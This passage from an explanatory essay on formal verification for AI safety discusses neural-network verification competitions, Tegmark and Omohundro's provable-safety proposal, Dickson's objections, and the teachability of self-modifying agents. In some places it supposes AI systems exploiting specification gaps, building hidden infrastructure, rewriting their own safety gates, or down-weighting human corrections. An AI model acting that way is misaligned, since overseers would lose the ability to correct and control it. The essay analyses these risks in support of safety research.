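Engineers can reduce this risk by having three computers vote. If each computer independently fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per trip, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But failures aren't always independent, and one power surge could affect all three.

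Software can also cause hardware faults. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A self-modifying agent could alter code this way without having any instruction to alter it. A proof that ruled this out would have to cover the physics of the chip as well as the program.

### Why learned systems are harder

So far, the designers have been able to read the formula for r. In a learned system, r may be a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic. A small one might compute

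r = w₁ max(0, u₁x + c₁) + w₂ max(0, u₂x + c₂) + …,

where the w's, u's and c's are parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit the training data.

The training program does have a line that states an aim, such as reducing the error in predicted delivery times. But that line isn't part of the finished network, and many sets of parameters can fit the training data equally well while giving different ratings to cases outside it. The designers of the red-floor robot had this problem.

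The designers of the delivery robot can still prove their inequality, because the code that compares ratings is outside the network. But they now know only that the robot picks whichever plan the network rates highest, and they can't tell by inspecting the network what earns a plan a high rating. If a single network turns camera images directly into motor commands, there may be no explicit list of plans or ratings to prove anything about.

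Language models are similar. Their code computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and then selects one. Someone could prove that the selection follows a certain rule without learning anything about the goals the model might pursue over a long conversation.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

Researchers can prove things about a network's outputs without knowing its goal. A typical proof shows that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. There are far too many such images to test, so verification tools calculate bounds that cover them all.

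For example, suppose a network computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and we want to prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows only that y is at most 2. If we consider negative and positive x separately, one term is always 0, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. Many tools combine bounds with this kind of splitting, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. A network with 300 such terms has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

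An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. Their networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organizers of both editions still call neural network verification an open problem.

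| Network's task in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Recognizing images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the problems, which a tool may fail to solve in the time allowed. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on the architecture and on how large a region of inputs the proof must cover.

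None of these problems is about a network's goal. The stability problem comes closest. A controller keeps a system stable if the system returns to a target state after a disturbance. To prove this, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls as the system runs. Like the countdown in a proof of liveness, it can show that something wanted will happen.

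A proof about a delivery robot might show that its steering always brings it back to the middle of the pavement from a chosen range of starting states. This is useful for predicting where the robot will go, if the equations describe its wheels correctly. But somebody had to specify the target in advance, so a proof like this wouldn't reveal what a more general network is aiming for.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Under the competition's rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that causes it, which the organizers check by running the network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, so in borderline cases a property can hold for the mathematical network but fail when a computer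 runs it.

The 2026 competition also introduced a specification language that can describe several networks at once. Designers of self-modifying agents could use it to specify that a new network's outputs stay within a fixed distance of the old one's on every input in some region. They could then carry over some guarantees to the successor without defining its goal. But small permitted changes can add up, so designers would have to compare each version with the original or limit the total change.

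### Verification of language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. Research on verifying language models therefore concentrates on small models, parts of models and simplified copies.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Among other things, it examines whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short readable program on every input in a stated range. A solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, can check this. The paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

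*BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to individual blocks of a network and combines them into a summary of the whole network. Each certificate records how accurately a simpler mechanism reproduces the block, and on what data. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a simpler machine that people can analyse. The paper's formal guarantees apply to a restricted architecture.

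*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews work on proving that a model's accuracy is above a certain level and that a circuit agrees with the whole model over a range of inputs. It adds that both kinds of proof currently work only on small models. A proof that a circuit matches a readable program could be a step towards identifying an agent's goal, if the program rated the agent's plans. The designers would also have to prove that no other part of the network could override the circuit.

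### Proof as a route to safety

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their main argument is that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. They also warn that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find the vulnerabilities, much as the adversaries found KataGo's.

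They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which will generally not be a neural network. They don't propose verifying today's language models. Special hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would do most of the work of writing the code and proving it correct.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that an AI could supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. Nobody then has to trust the system that proposes the action, as with the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for the MetaMath language that is only 300 lines of Python.

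An untrusted network could propose a route for the delivery robot, together with a proof that the route stays on the pavements shown on the map. The designers wouldn't need to know the network's goal. But errors in the map may do more harm with an untrusted network than with an honest one, because the untrusted network could search specifically for routes where the map is wrong.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes this dependence explicit. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, but like the supermartingale bounds on rewrites, it would still depend on someone showing that the numbers describe the real system.

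Building the world model remains a large part of the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but calls them challenging to construct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists them as a priority, along with formal verification.

AI has become more useful for writing verification tools. Vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition, is largely the product of two months' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI will make verification require less effort. But easier verification doesn't make a world model more accurate, and placing second doesn't prove that the verifier itself is correct.

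### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs establish facts about symbols, and that we can't expect strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that its software wouldn't fail because of certain internal faults. They didn't prove that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't break.

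Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 percent, which is a large improvement for a space agency but far from a guarantee of success.

He considers biology much harder to model. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless might require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and a map of just one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

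In the comments, Omohundro replied that designers can build systems to be verifiable, which was also CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. He added that known physics covers everyday phenomena and that engineers already have formal models for their own fields. Other commenters objected that these models often rely on measurements and on approximations suited to a particular use. Even if the known laws of physics are complete, a designer has to measure the relevant conditions and finish the calculation.

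Omohundro suggests a better answer to the DNA example, in which a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences and a synthesis machine could refuse to make anything else. The designers would then have to prove that the machine obeys the list, which wouldn't require simulating a human body. The board could still approve a harmful sequence, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a new sequence.

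Tegmark and Omohundro proposed some narrow guarantees, such as synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. But they also wrote that biochemical AI would not synthesize designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", which is the kind of claim Dickson criticizes. So a commenter under Dickson's post was only partly fair in complaining that it attacks a broader proposal than theirs.

Dickson also asks how a user could know that a machine matches the one in the proof. The factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have added a back door. With a chatbot on a distant server, the user can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro's special hardware could block unproved code, but users would first need a reason to trust the hardware. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspections.

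They disagree less about AI's ability to find proofs. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but he expects it to help too little with models, measurements and specifications before the dangerous systems arrive. Faster theorem proving makes verified software more practical, which Omohundro needs for his plan to protect computers and other infrastructure from hostile AI, but it doesn't refute Dickson.

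Another commenter pointed out that an AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, perhaps by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified software but denies that it is a substitute for working on AI safety. Secure infrastructure would limit what an unfriendly AI can do, but it would not make the AI friendly.

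### Whether an agent stays teachable

Designers who can't specify a friendly goal might settle for an agent that people can keep correcting. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this teachability in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. A self-modifying agent is teachable if, after any series of rewrites its safeguards permit, it can still learn from new human information and use it in its decisions. That information may include corrections, new constraints or different goals.

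Suppose the delivery robot learns from delivery times and from pedestrians' complaints. Complaints make it drive more slowly, which lowers its score, so each rewrite halves the weight it gives them. After ten rewrites, a complaint has 1/1,024 of its original effect. The robot may still pass its driving tests and process every complaint, but in practice people can hardly correct it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on artificial data. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it, and the two had almost the same accuracy, 91.7 and 91.5 percent. They then gave both the same corrective training and measured the improvement on new examples. The limited classifier gained 0.50 percentage points on average, and the other gained 0.44. The reported spreads, 0.39 and 0.33 points, are much larger than the difference, so this is weak evidence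 even for the small model.

Teachability is easier to specify than friendliness in that the designers don't have to say in advance which goals are good. But they still have to define who may correct the agent, what counts as a correction, and how much the agent must change in response. An agent that accepts corrections from anyone would also learn harmful goals from a malicious teacher.

A theorem by the same researchers covers part of what they want. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) measure the flexibility of a family of yes-or-no predictors by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of data points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each predictor in a family labels numbers above its own cut-off "yes" and numbers below it "no". This family has VC dimension 1, because it can give a single number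 either label but can't label the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher "no".

The family of all predictors an agent can reach by rewriting itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some method can, with high probability, get close to the family's best predictor using a number of examples that doesn't depend on where the data come from. If an agent uses polynomials to draw the boundary between "yes" and "no", and each rewrite may raise their degree, the VC dimension can grow without limit. A rule that keeps the degree at or below 20 limits the dimension to 21 for inputs on a line, and designers could prove from the code that every rewrite preserves this invariant.

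Wang and colleagues also describe a gate that accepts a rewrite only if the new predictor belongs to a fixed family of limited flexibility and its error on a validation set (data kept aside for checking) is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old predictor's. If the measured errors are within ε of the true errors, measurement error accounts for at most 2ε of the apparent improvement, so the true error falls by at least τ.

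This also limits how often the agent can rewrite itself. If its error starts at 30 percent, the lowest possible error is 10 percent, and each accepted rewrite must reduce the error by at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 rewrites. The probability that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with each rewrite, because the bound on measurement error covers the whole family at once.

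But learnability in this sense is weaker than teachability. The guarantee for the gate compares an agent's final predictor with the best one in its final family. If that family has shrunk to a single predictor, the agent already has the best one, but no correction can change what it does. Wang and colleagues recognize this danger, and a limit on flexibility doesn't prevent it. The designers would also need to prove that the agent keeps enough options and keeps giving corrections enough weight.

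The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but people often need to correct an agent because its surroundings or their own rules have changed. The gate offers no protection if the agent can rewrite it. The researchers suggest placing the gate outside the agent's control, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit. Requiring the agent to prove that its successors will preserve the limit could bring back the Löbian obstacle.

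Wang and colleagues call for "proof" that a rewritten agent remains correctable, but most of their practical proposals are tests and audits. One is to give the agent a fixed set of corrections and see how much it changes. These tests could catch the robot that halves the weight of complaints, but they can't prove that it would stay teachable after every permitted series of rewrites.

### Smaller properties worth proving

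Designers can prove some useful properties without a definition of friendliness or a theory of how the agent learns. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. On the delivery robot, a separate controller could reject every motor command above 6 km/h. The controller could be a short program, so its designers could prove that it does this even if the planner is a neural network. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot would have one-sixteenth as much at 6 km/h as at 24 km/h. The speed limit would still depend on working motors and a working speed sensor, and the robot could still block the ramp.

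A robot's stop button could cut the power through a circuit that bypasses the planner. Engineers could prove that pressing the button disconnects the motors whenever the parts work. They would have to prove separately that the robot won't drive away before anyone can reach the button.

The designers could also give the robot a screen that reliably displays its beliefs. Before the robot set off, the screen would show the chosen plan, its rating, and the parts of the map that affected the rating. The designers would have to prove that the screen shows the same stored values that the planner uses, and that the robot can't move until the screen has shown them. Every rewrite would have to preserve both properties. The proof would be about how information moves through the program, so it wouldn't depend on whether the map is accurate or the rating is good.

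This is harder if the planner is a neural network, because its beliefs may not have labelled places in memory. The designers would have to find which internal values represent those beliefs, and an accurate display of the wrong values could mislead people. People also can't review thousands of decisions a second, so they might reserve the display for rare or irreversible actions. But if the robot planned to cross the frozen pond, someone who knew the town could see "car park" on the screen and stop it.
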